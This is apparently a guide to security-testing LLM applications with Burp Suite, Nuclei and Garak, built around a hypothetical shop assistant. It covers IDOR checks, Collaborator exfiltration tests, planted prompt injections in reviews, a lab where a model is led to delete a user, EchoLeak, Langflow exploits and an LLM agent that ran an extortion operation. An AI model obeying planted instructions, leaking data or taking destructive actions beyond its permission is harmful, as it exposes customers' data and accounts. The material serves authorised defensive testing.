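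A web page normally shows buttons only for the user's own content. The request includes a number that identifies the content. Most users never see this number, and a developer may assume that it always matches what the page offered. A tester can use a proxy to send a different number and see whether the server checks it.

Burp records the customer's message to the shop assistant and the answer that comes back. The system prompt, the retrieved reviews and the tool calls stay on the shop's servers, where Burp can't record them, unless the browser takes part in those steps. A proxy is therefore more useful for finding a missing account check than for working out why the model followed an instruction in a review.

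TrustedSec's *MCP in Burp Suite* explains that testers can find traffic from MCP servers, which connect models to tools, difficult to work with in Burp. These servers typically use WebSockets or Server-Sent Events, which keep a connection open for a stream of messages. The article describes a Burp extension written to help.

### Testing the shop assistant with two accounts

Suppose the shop numbers each conversation with its assistant. A tester wants to know whether one customer can read another's conversation, so she opens accounts A and B. In B, she tells the assistant that her gift message is "KETTLE-" followed by eight random letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion possible endings (36⁸), so if the full message appears in account A, the model almost certainly didn't invent it.

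She begins with **Proxy**, which records the traffic while she sends a message from each account. Each request contains a login cookie and a conversation number. The recorded traffic shows which number belongs to which account and what a normal exchange looks like.

**Repeater** lets her edit a recorded request and send it again. She takes a request from A that asks what the gift message was and sends it unchanged. Then she replaces only the conversation number with B's, keeping A's cookie. She looks for the marker instead of comparing the two replies line by line, as she could for an ordinary web page, because a model may word its answer differently each time.

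| Reply to the edited request | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Contains B's marker | The server loaded B's conversation for A | Save both exchanges, stop and report |
| An access error | The server rejected the number | Check other requests that use it, such as exporting a chat |
| A normal answer without the marker | The server ignored the number, or the model didn't repeat the marker | Repeat the test and look at B's conversation |
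| Details that neither account entered | The model invented them, or they belong to a stranger | Stop and tell the program |

Checking B's conversation matters because the edited request might add a message there even if the reply reveals nothing, which would let one customer alter another's chat. Hodkasia's request was a GraphQL mutation, which is meant to change data, so a similar test could alter content as well as read it.

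Repeater keeps a history of requests and replies, as TrustedSec's *Intro to Web App Security Testing* notes, so a tester can return to the exact pair that showed the flaw.

**Intruder** sends many versions of a request automatically. In PortSwigger's *Testing for IDORs* (2026), the tester marks the account name in a request, loads a list of usernames and starts a "Sniper" attack, which tries each name in that position. Requests for two other users' pages return the status code 200, meaning they succeeded. PortSwigger treats this as a sign of possible access and confirms the flaw only if the replies contain those users' pages. Checking the replies matters even more for a chat assistant, whose server may return 200 with a refusal.

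Intruder can also expose strangers' data. PortSwigger's *Enumerating identifiers* (2025) suggests cycling through possible order numbers and viewing the details, which on a live shop would reveal other customers' orders. The tester should instead load only numbers from her own accounts. If her accounts A and B have five conversations each, she can request all ten with A's cookie. A correct server returns A's five conversations and refuses B's.

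She could also use Intruder to count how often a prompt injection works, as long as each attempt starts a new conversation.

Her report should include the original and edited requests, both replies, the times, and a note that she owns both accounts. She should replace the login cookies with placeholders, because anyone with a working cookie may be able to use the account. Burp can share saved requests through an encrypted link, a feature that PortSwigger added in *Professional / Community 2026.2* (2026). The written steps should still be complete without the link, because a triager may not use Burp.

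### Confirming a request to an outside server

Some effects never appear in the assistant's reply. The assistant might open a web address in the background and then answer as usual. **Collaborator** can detect this by generating unique addresses on a server that PortSwigger runs. Burp checks that server for contacts every 60 seconds. Nuclei, the scanner covered in the next section, also uses an outside server for some checks.

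Using account A, the tester gives the assistant a Collaborator address and asks for a summary of the page. Collaborator may then receive a DNS lookup, which finds the server's IP address, and an HTTP request, which fetches the page. If a test with a normal web address produces a lookup but no HTTP request, PortSwigger considers this a strong sign that the site's network blocks outgoing web traffic.

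| Collaborator's record | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing reached Collaborator while she was checking | The fetch may come later, or a firewall may have blocked it |
| DNS lookup only | A system looked up the address | Which system did so, and whether it tried to open the page |
| DNS lookup and HTTP request | A system requested the page | Whether the shop allows this, and whether private data left |
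| HTTP request containing B's marker | Data from B's account reached an outside server | How often it works, and what the victim has to do |

If the Collaborator server receives no contact, that is only weak evidence of safety. Firewalls block known Collaborator domains, which hides real flaws from testers, so PortSwigger adds new domains to the public service from time to time. Contacts can also arrive long after the test, for example when the assistant reads a stored review the next day. A tester who uses a different address for each place she tests can identify which text caused a late contact.

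To prove a data leak, the tester has to show that data from the victim's account reached the outside server. A fetch alone isn't enough, because she supplied the address and the request may contain nothing she didn't already know. Opening links may also be an intended feature of the assistant.

She can put a new marker in B's order history and leave it out of the attacker's text. She then places a harmless test instruction in content that B's assistant will read, and asks an ordinary question as B. If Collaborator receives the marker, the assistant or the page around it sent out private data. She shouldn't put the instruction in a public kettle review, because other customers' assistants could read it. The shop could provide a hidden test product instead.

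The source of the request helps locate the flaw. If it came from the shop's network, a server probably opened the address, and the shop would fix this by restricting that server's outgoing requests. If it came from the tester's own connection, her browser may have loaded an image in the reply, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The shop would fix that by restricting what its chat page loads.

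A server that opens any address may also be able to reach systems inside the shop's network. PortSwigger suggests internal systems as a follow-up target, but many bounty rules forbid testing them. The tester can report that the server fetched an outside address and ask permission before trying an internal one.

According to PortSwigger, only the copy of Burp that created a Collaborator address can retrieve the interactions recorded for it. A triager therefore can't use the address in a report to look up the tester's results. The tester has to include the full request and its time in the report, and the triager can repeat the test with a new address.

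### Mapping the assistant's tools

PortSwigger runs free training labs on attacks against LLM applications. In the method described in its *Web LLM attacks*, the tester first identifies everything the model reads, including indirect sources such as web pages and emails. The tester then works out which data and functions the model can use, and tests those for flaws. The simplest way to find the functions is to ask the model.

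PortSwigger's lab on excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it can safely use, has a shop's live chat with access to a function for debugging the database. The learner asks the assistant what functions it has and what input the debugging function takes. That function accepts any database command, so the learner has the assistant list the users and then delete one. PortSwigger warns that learners may have to rephrase their messages because the lab uses a live model.

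On a real program, the tester should stop well before deleting anything. She should also verify the model's list of functions, because a model can omit a function or invent one. Suppose the shop assistant lists functions for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. From account A, she could ask it to look up an order she placed from account B and check the answer for a marker in B's delivery note. She could test the email function by asking it to write to an address she owns but hasn't registered with either account. Refunds involve real money, so she should agree on a test order with the shop first.

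A refusal doesn't show that the function is secure. If the shop's order function has no ownership check but the model misuses it in only 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times will more likely than not see only refusals. PortSwigger advises developers to treat every function a model can call as public and to enforce access rules in the application, because attackers can usually get around instructions in a prompt.

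Burp can sometimes let a tester probe the application without going through the model. In one design that PortSwigger describes, the model returns a function name and its inputs, and the client software makes the call. If the client is the customer's browser, the call appears in Proxy, and the tester can change the order number in Repeater. The result no longer depends on how the model responds, so the triager can reproduce it easily. If the shop's server makes the call, the tester has to test through the chat and count her attempts.

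### Burp's connection to outside models and its own agent

PortSwigger has added AI to Burp in stages. Version 2025.2 of Burp Suite Professional added features such as an AI filter for irrelevant scanner findings. *MCP Server* (Daniel S and Allen, 2025) is an extension that connects Burp to outside AI clients, with automatic installation for Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The receiving company's policies apply to data that the extension sends out.

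On July 27, 2026, PortSwigger released a public beta of Burp AT, an agent that tests websites with Burp's tools. It can search recorded traffic, resend requests, run Intruder and create Collaborator addresses, according to PortSwigger's *Tools* (2026). Hutchings (2026), in *Introducing Burp AT*, reports that one early user had it analyze 66,000 lines of compressed JavaScript, which helped uncover a critical flaw. The vendor chose this single success, and it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. A paid Professional license includes a small monthly allowance, and individual subscriptions for heavier use cost $19 to $249 a month.

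The user chooses how much the agent may do without asking:

| Mode | When Burp AT asks for approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | According to the permission set for each tool |
| Smart, the default | When an AI judges an action to be risky |
| Autonomous | Only for a few high-impact tools |

*From capable AI models to trusted security testing* (Hughes, 2026) argues that telling an agent to stay in scope doesn't enforce the scope, and that using a second model to supervise the first has the same weakness. Burp therefore uses ordinary code to check scope and permissions before a tool runs. In Smart mode, an AI still decides when to ask the user, and PortSwigger's *Configuring autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that the AI may sometimes act when the user would have wanted to be asked first.

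Scripts can bypass the scope check by contacting a target directly, according to PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling* (2026). Custom scripts always need approval, but scripts supplied with PortSwigger's own testing skills run without approval in Smart mode. A tester who needs a strict limit has to disable the scripting tools.

Even a perfectly enforced scope wouldn't protect other customers. The scope identifies hosts and web addresses, so if the shop's order pages are in scope, a stranger's order is too. Burp can't identify an order's owner from its number. An agent looking for an IDOR might try neighboring numbers, as PortSwigger's tutorial suggests. For this test, the tester should use Manual mode, require approval for each request and for Intruder, and give the agent the exact numbers of her own orders.

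PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* warns that content on the target website could make an AI scanner leak information or take unintended actions. A malicious kettle review could therefore affect the tester's agent as well as the shop's assistant. Burp AT handles login cookies, reads text from strangers and can send requests, so it meets all three conditions in Willison's rule of thumb.

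Burp AT also poses a confidentiality risk because it sends full requests and replies, including any sensitive data in them, to PortSwigger and to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. PortSwigger's contracts bar the model providers from keeping the data, but PortSwigger stores the conversations with no fixed deletion date. Before using the agent, a researcher should check whether the bounty program allows her to share unpublished flaws or its users' data with another company.

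PortSwigger tells users to treat each finding as a lead to verify. Burp AT attaches the requests and replies to each issue it reports, and Burp's Logger records the agent's traffic. The tester should rely on those records more than on the agent's summary because, as Hughes notes, a model's description of its own actions can be wrong. For a suspected IDOR, she should repeat the request herself in Repeater, confirm that the marker came from her second account, and check that the second account hadn't shared the conversation. Account A could open a shared conversation even if the ownership check worked.

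## Nuclei: finding exposed and unpatched LLM servers

Nuclei is an open-source scanner from ProjectDiscovery. Unlike Burp Suite, which suits close work on one request, it sends prepared requests to many servers and lists the replies that match a rule. Nuclei can show that the software behind an LLM application is out of date or open to anyone on the internet, but it reveals little about how the model behaves.

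### From a target list to a version number

Suppose the shop runs its assistant on three servers, all within the scope of its bounty program. Each responds to a request for `/version` with a product name and version number, such as `{"product": "ShopLM", "version": "1.2.0"}`. A researcher wants to know which version each server is running.

She first saves the three addresses in a text file, one per line. Nuclei also accepts other inputs, including traffic exported from Burp, according to ProjectDiscovery's *Running Nuclei*. She then writes a template, a text file in the YAML format that defines the request and the rule. This one follows the outline in ProjectDiscovery's *Nuclei Template Structure*:

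```yaml
id: shop-model-server-version

info:
  name: Shop model server version
  author: kettle-tester
  severity: info
  tags: detect,llm

http:
  - method: GET
    path:
      - "{{BaseURL}}/version"

    matchers-condition: and
    matchers:
      - type: status
        status:
          - 200
      - type: word
        part: body
        words:
          - "ShopLM"

    extractors:
      - type: json
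        part: body
        name: version
        json:
          - ".version"
```

Nuclei replaces `{{BaseURL}}` with each address on the list and requests the page. The matchers then test the reply, which must have the status code 200 and contain the word "ShopLM". ProjectDiscovery's *Matchers* describes seven types of matcher, including exact words, patterns and the length of the reply. By default, one successful matcher is enough, so without the `matchers-condition: and` line, any page that loaded normally would count as a model server.

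The extractor copies the version number into the result, so the researcher has a record of what the server returned. ProjectDiscovery's *Extractors* gives the syntax for this type of extractor and four others. The template's author chooses the severity label, which is `info` here because reading a version number doesn't demonstrate a flaw.

She runs the template with this command:

```
nuclei -l targets.txt -t shop-version.yaml -rate-limit 1 -H "X-BugBounty-Hacker: h1/her-name"
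```

The header identifies the traffic as hers, which many programs require. The rate limit allows one request per second, while Nuclei's default is 150. A ten-minute scan at the default rate could send 90,000 requests, which would take 25 hours at one per second.

The `-t` option matters most for safety. Without it, Nuclei runs most of its community-contributed templates, some of which attack the target. In ProjectDiscovery's example scan, 8 of the 11 matches contain an address on an outside server, because those templates try to make the target contact it. Burp's Collaborator uses the same method. The researcher can list the selected templates with `-tl` and read them with `-td` before sending anything.

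### Langflow's missing login check

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and other LLM applications by connecting visual components into "flows". These flows often contain API keys and passwords, so an attacker who controls a Langflow server may also gain access to databases and cloud accounts.

*Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes a flaw that Sunkavally found in Langflow for the security company Horizon3.ai. The server checked Python code with a function that could run parts of that code, and it accepted requests from people who hadn't logged in. Anyone who could reach the server over the internet could therefore take it over.

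MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. It rates the flaw critical (CVSS 9.8 out of 10) and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* also classifies it as code injection.

The fix put the function behind a login. Logged-in users can still run code on the server, because Langflow allows this by design. Sunkavally therefore doubts four earlier CVEs, which seem to assume that the attacker already has an account or that the owner has turned logins off. A bounty researcher should likewise check that she can run code without an account, because running it from her own account is an intended feature and not a flaw.

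Horizon3.ai reported the problem on GitHub on February 22, 2025. Three days later, it also tried to reach DataStax, one of Langflow's backers, through HackerOne as a fallback. The developers merged a fix on March 5, after Horizon3.ai had also emailed DataStax. HackerOne triaged the report on March 17, and the fixed version came out on March 31.

On May 5 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until May 26 to act. Some owners still hadn't upgraded more than a year later. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion operation that an LLM agent ran from start to finish, getting in through this flaw.

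### Newer versions with other flaws

Version 1.3.0 fixed only the first of these five flaws, all of which attackers have since targeted:

| Flaw | Versions affected | Login needed? | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | No | Run code |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Before 1.7.1 | No | Read files, including the key that signs login tokens |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 1.8.2 and earlier | No | Run code |
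| CVE-2026-55255 | Before 1.9.2 | Yes | Run another user's flow |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Until the fix in 1.10.1 | No | Run code on a default installation |

A server on version 1.5.0 has the first fix but none of the others, and the list of flaws has kept growing. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that needs no login, and *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw in October. Because a template that checks for one CVE can't rule out the rest, a researcher should record the server's exact version and compare it with current advisories.

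Fixes can lead people to new flaws. Aviral Srivastava found CVE-2026-33017 while studying how the developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The new flaw was the same kind of mistake at a different endpoint. Attackers began trying to exploit the new flaw within 20 hours of the advisory, although nobody had published exploit code.

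Owners sometimes have more time to find a flaw before attacks begin. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that Nuclei's collection gained a template for that flaw on July 13, 2026, and that CrowdSec saw the first attack attempt on August 19. An owner who ran new templates every week could have found the flaw between those dates. But CrowdSec only started looking for these attacks on August 3, so it could have missed earlier ones.

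CrowdSec tells owners to replace the signing key after they upgrade. Otherwise, an attacker who copied the old key could keep using it, even though a version check would show a fully patched server.

CVE-2026-55255 is a missing ownership check, like the flaw that exposed other people's Meta AI prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), one attacker ran other users' flows and prompted those flows to leak their API keys. A version number suggests that a server has this flaw, but to prove it, the researcher needs two accounts of her own and a harmless flow in the second. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-9198 affects default installations, so for that flaw she also needs to know whether the owner changed the settings.

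### What a match establishes

Suppose the shop's servers run Langflow, and a similar template finds version 1.2.0 on one of them. The match establishes that something at that address reports an affected version. The researcher still has to check several things by hand:

- **Ownership.** The server may belong to a supplier, in which case the shop can't authorize tests on it.
- **The version number.** Some companies patch software without changing the number it reports.
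- **Access.** The shop may have put its own login page or a firewall rule in front of the vulnerable function.

If the rules allow it, a researcher can often check access without exploiting anything by sending the function an empty request while logged out. If the server refuses because she has no login, the fix or another barrier is probably working. If it returns an error about missing input, her request probably got past the login check. She has run no code in either case, and a triager can easily compare the two replies.

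Google doesn't treat a visible version number as a bug. Its general web rules, as of February 2025, require a researcher who finds outdated software to confirm that it has noteworthy flaws and explain why they may pose a risk in the way Google uses it. Microsoft likewise rejects scanner output that comes without an analysis. A report on the shop's server should therefore include the version, the CVE, the result of the access check and what the server could reach, such as the refund system.

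Sunkavally published a template that provides stronger evidence because it runs a command on the server and checks the reply for the contents of a system file. Owners can use a test like this on their own servers to confirm that an upgrade worked. A researcher needs explicit permission to run it on someone else's server, where even a harmless command would otherwise be a break-in.

A scan with no matches is weaker evidence, because the server may have been offline, blocked the scanner or used an unusual address for its version page. Nuclei can save every request and reply, so the researcher can distinguish a server that returned version 1.11.5 from one that never responded.

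### How many LLM servers are exposed

Censys (2026), a company that maps the internet, counted more than 294,000 IP addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI and LLM tools, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier, in October 2025. The figures come from a preview of its annual *State of the Internet* report.

The number of exposed Langflow servers increased by 169% over the same period. Censys counted 18 Langflow CVEs from 2024 to 2026, 14 of them with a CVSS score above 8.0. Exposure of LiteLLM, which gives applications a single connection to many model providers, rose by 97%. Attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM that lets them send database commands without logging in. One compromised LiteLLM server can reveal a company's API keys for every provider it uses.

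These figures are counts of servers that Censys could reach, and many of them may be patched or require a login. An IP address also doesn't always correspond to a single company. Some of the servers may be fakes that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys later removed hosts from the same preview's count of industrial control systems because they were probably not real devices, but it announced no such correction for AI tools.

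Censys considers any exposed Langflow server a critical finding. That is sensible for owners because new flaws appear often, but a bounty program would probably reject a report that showed only the login page of a fully updated server.

### Why fixed rules suit prompt injection poorly

A Nuclei template for a known server flaw works on thousands of servers because they all run the same code, and a vulnerable version gives much the same reply to the same request. Whether a prompt injection works depends on each application's model, system prompt, tools and data, so a message that works on one shop's assistant may fail on another's.

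The reply is also hard to judge with a fixed rule. Suppose a template tells the assistant to write "KETTLE-7Q" and looks for that text in the reply. "I can't write KETTLE-7Q" would match even though the assistant refused. The researcher could avoid this false positive by sending the text in two halves and asking the assistant to join them, but a match would then show only that the assistant followed a harmless user request, which is expected behavior.

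Injections often work only some of the time, so a template that sends one request can easily miss a real flaw, and repeating the request tests only that exact wording. The serious consequences may also occur outside the reply that Nuclei checks. For example, a planted review could make the assistant email another customer's order history the next day. Nuclei's outside server could record a web request that carried the data, but not an ordinary email.

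Templates can take a value from one reply and use it in the next request, so a template could open a conversation and then continue it. This lets the template reach the assistant, but doesn't solve the problem of judging what the assistant did.

Some templates target LLM applications. The security company Wallarm published one that finds exposed MCP servers by sending standard requests, such as one for a list of the server's tools. Wallarm rates a match as "high" severity, but a bug bounty program may rate it lower if the server is public on purpose and its tools are harmless.

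Nuclei also has an `-ai` option, introduced in ProjectDiscovery's *Reinventing custom detections and vulnerability management*, which generates a template from a plain-language description of a check and runs it. Chaddha explains in *From CVE to Template* that the company wanted to produce templates for new CVEs faster. The AI helps write the template, but the scan still sends the template's requests and applies its matchers. Faster template writing is valuable when attackers need only 20 hours, but it doesn't make prompt injection easier to recognize. Garak, covered in the next section, sends many prompts to a model and assesses its answers.

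Because the option generates and runs a template in one step, the researcher may not have read the requests before they reach the target. She can try the prompt on a test server she owns, read the template that Nuclei saves, and then run that file against the target. ProjectDiscovery also keeps generated templates in the user's cloud account, which raises the same confidentiality problem as Burp AT.

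### When a program allows scanning

Many programs restrict automated tools. In May 2026 the project pwnkit examined the rules of 590 programs on HackerOne and published the results in pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026):

| Policy on automation | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discouraged, or allowed only with caution | 198 | 33.6% |
| Not mentioned | 259 | 43.9% |
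| Explicitly allowed, with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

These figures are a rough guide. The project makes an automated testing tool, so it has a stake in the subject, and it kept its data private. It sorted the programs by searching their rules for words such as "scanner" and "automated" near words such as "prohibited". That search could mistake "do not submit unverified scanner output" for a ban on scanning. The second group also includes programs whose rules mention rate limits, and some of those may in effect permit slow scans. So the share that allows automation could be well above 0.3%.

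About half of the 590 programs pay no bounties, so the percentages don't describe paid programs alone. They don't describe LLM applications specifically either.

The audit's practical advice is more reliable than its percentages. A ban on automated tools applies even if the scan finds a real flaw, and HackerOne can penalize researchers for misusing automated and AI tools. If the shop's rules don't mention scanners, that isn't permission, so the researcher should ask before she runs even the three-request version check.

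Programs that do allow scanning may limit its speed. Intigriti, another bounty platform, warns that some companies require a rate limit for Nuclei and Burp's Intruder, and gives one request per second as an example. Google sets no number in its general rules but discourages tools that automatically generate "very significant volumes of traffic". A long scan at Nuclei's default of 150 requests per second could easily generate that much traffic.

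The target list needs as much care as the scan speed. In pwnkit's audit, 23 of the 292 paid programs supplied no usable targets through HackerOne's machine-readable scope, so a researcher had to find them in the written rules. Nuclei can also fetch targets from internet search engines, including Censys. This option is dangerous for a bounty researcher because it can return exposed Langflow servers anywhere in the world, and most of their owners have never given her permission to test them.

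## Garak: from a scan of a model to a reportable finding

Garak is NVIDIA's free, open-source scanner for large language models and the applications built on them. It sends a target many prompts designed to make it fail and uses software to judge each reply. The *garak* paper (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the scanner to Nmap, which maps a network by sending packets and analyzing the responses.

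Garak tests whether prompts can make a model misbehave, which Nuclei's fixed rules handle badly. It doesn't check the surrounding system for missing access controls or ways to run code, so it wouldn't find the order page that opens to the wrong account. It also produces many false positives.

### One attempt, from prompt to hit log

The current release, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes, according to Garak's page on the Python package index. A probe is a set of prompts aimed at one weakness. Consider an invented probe that asks the shop assistant to summarize a delivery note. One line of the note tells the reader to end every answer with "TEAPOT-4". Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* names the parts that handle such a test:

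1. The probe writes the prompt and puts it in a record called an attempt.
2. A "buff", if the tester has turned one on, rewrites the prompt, for example by paraphrasing or translating it.
3. The generator, which is Garak's connection to the target, sends the prompt and adds the replies to the attempt. By default it sends each prompt five times.
4. A detector gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. In this case it searches for "TEAPOT-4".
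5. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold, normally 0.5, and counts the reply as a hit or a pass.

Garak's *Reporting* describes the three main files that a scan leaves. The full report records every attempt with its prompt, replies and detector results. Each entry has a status: 0 if Garak never sent the prompt, 1 if it has a reply but no evaluation, and 2 if it has both. A tester can therefore tell a clean scan from one in which the assistant was offline. The hit log contains only the attempts that Garak scored as successes, and an HTML page summarizes the scores. A bounty researcher will probably read the hit log first but needs the full report to count the attempts that failed.

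If one of the five replies contains "TEAPOT-4", the attack success rate for that prompt is 20%. Garak also reports a figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is a hit. For *n* replies with *c* hits, the standard formula is:

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. If one of five replies is a hit, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. A persistent attacker's success rate would be closer to the higher figures.

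### How Garak compares one model with others

Garak gives each result an absolute grade and a relative grade, both on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The absolute grade depends on the share of replies that passed, and the relative grade on how a set of other models did on the same probe and detector. According to Garak's *Calibration*, the set includes recent models of several sizes, with at most two from any provider and a preference for models with public weights.

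The relative grade uses a Z-score, which is the target's pass rate minus the set's average, divided by the set's standard deviation. If the models in the set pass 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a target that passes 60% of the time has a Z-score of about +1.3. Garak would grade that as much better than average, even though 40% of the attacks succeeded.

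Garak can also combine the results of its most important probes into a single score from 1.0 to 5.0. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on this score instead of the full results a security risk, "without exceptions". Scores are comparable only between scans that use the same Garak version and settings, and they tend to get worse with newer versions.

These grades may help a company choose a model, but they are of little use in a bounty report. A triager who learns that an assistant scored 2 out of 5 still doesn't know what an attacker could do to a customer. Derczynski and colleagues think it is pointless to treat Garak's results as a benchmark, because a failure that matters in one setting may be irrelevant in another.

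### A scan of the shop assistant

The shop first builds a test copy of its site with invented customers, email that goes only to test inboxes, and refunds that move no money. Otherwise, a successful attack prompt could make the assistant issue a real refund each of the five times Garak sends it. An outside researcher needs the shop's permission to scan even the test copy.

Garak can reach the assistant through the same web interface that the chat page uses. This settings file, `shop.yaml`, combines options from Garak's configuration guide and its documentation for web connections:

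```yaml
run:
  generations: 5
  soft_probe_prompt_cap: 40
  user_agent: "garak/{version} kettle-tester"

plugins:
  target_type: rest
  generators:
    rest:
      RestGenerator:
        uri: ADDRESS_OF_THE_TEST_CHAT
        key_env_var: SHOP_TEST_KEY
        headers:
          Authorization: "$KEY"
        req_template_json_object:
          message: "$INPUT"
        response_json: true
        response_json_field: reply
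        request_timeout: 60
```

Garak replaces `$INPUT` with each prompt and `$KEY` with the login key for a test account. The names `message` and `reply` must match those in the shop's requests, and a tester can find them by looking at one chat message in Burp. The file gives no conversation number, on the assumption that the shop's server then starts a new conversation for each request. If every prompt went into the same conversation, an early success could affect all later replies.

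The tester then chooses one family of probes:

```
garak --config shop.yaml --spec probes.latentinjection
```

Without the `--spec` option, Garak runs every probe that is active by default. Many of these probes test for problems that bounty programs exclude, so selecting only the relevant ones saves time and money.

| Probe family | What a hit suggests | What the tester still has to check |
|---|---|---|
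| `latentinjection` | The model followed an instruction inside other text | Whether a stranger's review could carry the instruction, and whether it led to an action |
| `promptinject` | The user's text overrode the operator's instructions | Whether the user gained anything at the shop's expense |
| `sysprompt_extraction` | The reply reveals part of the system prompt | Whether the text is genuine and contains a secret |
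| `web_injection` | The reply could attack the page that displays it | Whether the shop's chat page runs or loads it |
| `agent_breaker` | A tool did something it shouldn't | Whether the server's log shows the tool call |
| `dan`, `malwaregen`, `donotanswer` | A jailbreak worked | Whether the program accepts jailbreaks at all |
| `misleading`, `snowball` | The model gave a wrong answer | Usually nothing, because few programs pay for this |

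Some probes adjust their number of prompts to a cap, which is 256 by default. At five tries per prompt, one such probe sends 1,280 requests, which take about 21 minutes at one per second. The cap of 40 in the settings file reduces this to 200 requests. Cutting prompts is usually better than cutting tries, because a single try often misses a working injection.

Garak's main settings include no limit on requests per second, but it waits and retries when a server returns status code 429 ("too many requests"), so the shop can enforce a limit on its side. The tester should also leave Garak's option for parallel attempts off, which is the default. The `user_agent` line identifies the traffic as hers.

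This scan does not test a real indirect injection, because garak sends the `latentinjection` prompts through the chat box, as if the customer had pasted in a document. A hit shows that the assistant obeys instructions in pasted text. It might not obey them in a review written by someone else, because the shop may label reviews as untrusted, shorten them or screen them before the model reads them.

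The shop's engineers can close this gap, because Garak accepts any Python function as a generator. They could write one that saves each prompt as a review of a hidden test product, asks about that product from a second test account, and returns the assistant's reply with a log of its tool calls. The detector could then check the log for a forbidden email as well as the reply for a suspicious sentence. An outside researcher normally can't see that log, but she can check her own test inbox for the email.

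### A scan of the bare model

The shop could instead point Garak directly at the rented model through the developer's API. This is easier to set up, but it leaves out the reviews, the tools, the shop's filters and the page that displays the answer. It also leaves out the refund policy, unless the tester replaces Garak's default system prompt, which is only a placeholder, with the shop's own.

Running the same probes against both targets helps locate a problem:

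| Hits on the bare model | Hits on the shop assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | The shop's instructions or filters block these prompts, at least in this wording |
| Few | Many | Something the shop added, such as its system prompt or a tool, creates the weakness, or the detector misreads the assistant's style |
| Many | Many | The weakness comes from the model and the shop does little to contain it |
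| Few | Few | These prompts don't work, though others might |

A scan with few hits is weak evidence that a model is safe, because Garak's ready-made prompts are public and developers can train their models to resist them. Derczynski and colleagues describe how fixed sets of prompts lose value this way, and they designed some probes to adapt to the target's replies. Anyone can also run the same scan, so a bounty researcher who finds a real flaw with the default settings is more likely to be reporting a duplicate.

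A jailbreak of the bare model is for the model's developer to handle, if it belongs in any bounty program. A hit on the bare model also can't show harm to the shop's customers, because the model has no access to their orders.

### Why 67 hits can contain only 18 successes

Garak can attack the shop assistant 1,000 times by sending 200 prompts five times each. Suppose the assistant follows the planted instruction in 2% of its replies, and the detector catches 90% of these successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the failed ones.

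| | The attack worked | The attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak reports a hit | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Garak reports a pass | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 hits are real, or about 27%. The detector is fairly good, but failed attacks outnumber successful ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false positives produces most of the hits. If the attack worked 20% of the time instead of 2%, 180 of 220 hits would be real, or 82%. A hit is therefore less likely to be real when the application resists attack well, and a perfectly secure assistant would still produce about 50 hits, all of them false.

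Garak publishes quality grades for some of its detectors, but a good grade doesn't rule out this problem. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of reported hits that are real and recall as the share of real hits that the detector finds. It combines them into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a test set where half the examples were real hits, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 95% and an F1 score of 0.92, which Garak rates "excellent". In the scan above, its precision is 27% and its F1 score is 0.41.

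If a tester knows a detector's error rates, she can correct the total:

true success rate = (hit rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the scan, that is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. Garak's confidence intervals also account for detector errors when those errors have been measured, and otherwise assume a perfect detector. The correction is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 7%, the formula would give a negative success rate. The correction also doesn't show which 18 hits are real, so someone has to read all 67.

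Repeating each prompt makes false positives more visible in the hit@k figures. If each reply from a secure assistant has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of prompts will show at least one hit in five tries. In practice the errors often aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a polite answer will flag it every time the assistant repeats it. A second scan with the same detector can therefore reproduce the false positive.

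Garak's MitigationBypass detector can produce such errors. It looks for phrases taken from old ChatGPT refusals and reports a hit when it finds none. If the shop assistant responds to an attack with "Let's get back to your kettle order", it has refused, but the detector may count the attack as a success.

### How often the detectors are wrong

In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how much Garak's results depend on its detectors. They ran 25 attack categories from Garak 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then had another language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same replies. Garak's default detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

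To find out which was right, the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a separate verifier for the 22 disputed categories. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Attack category | Garak's default detector | Grok-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
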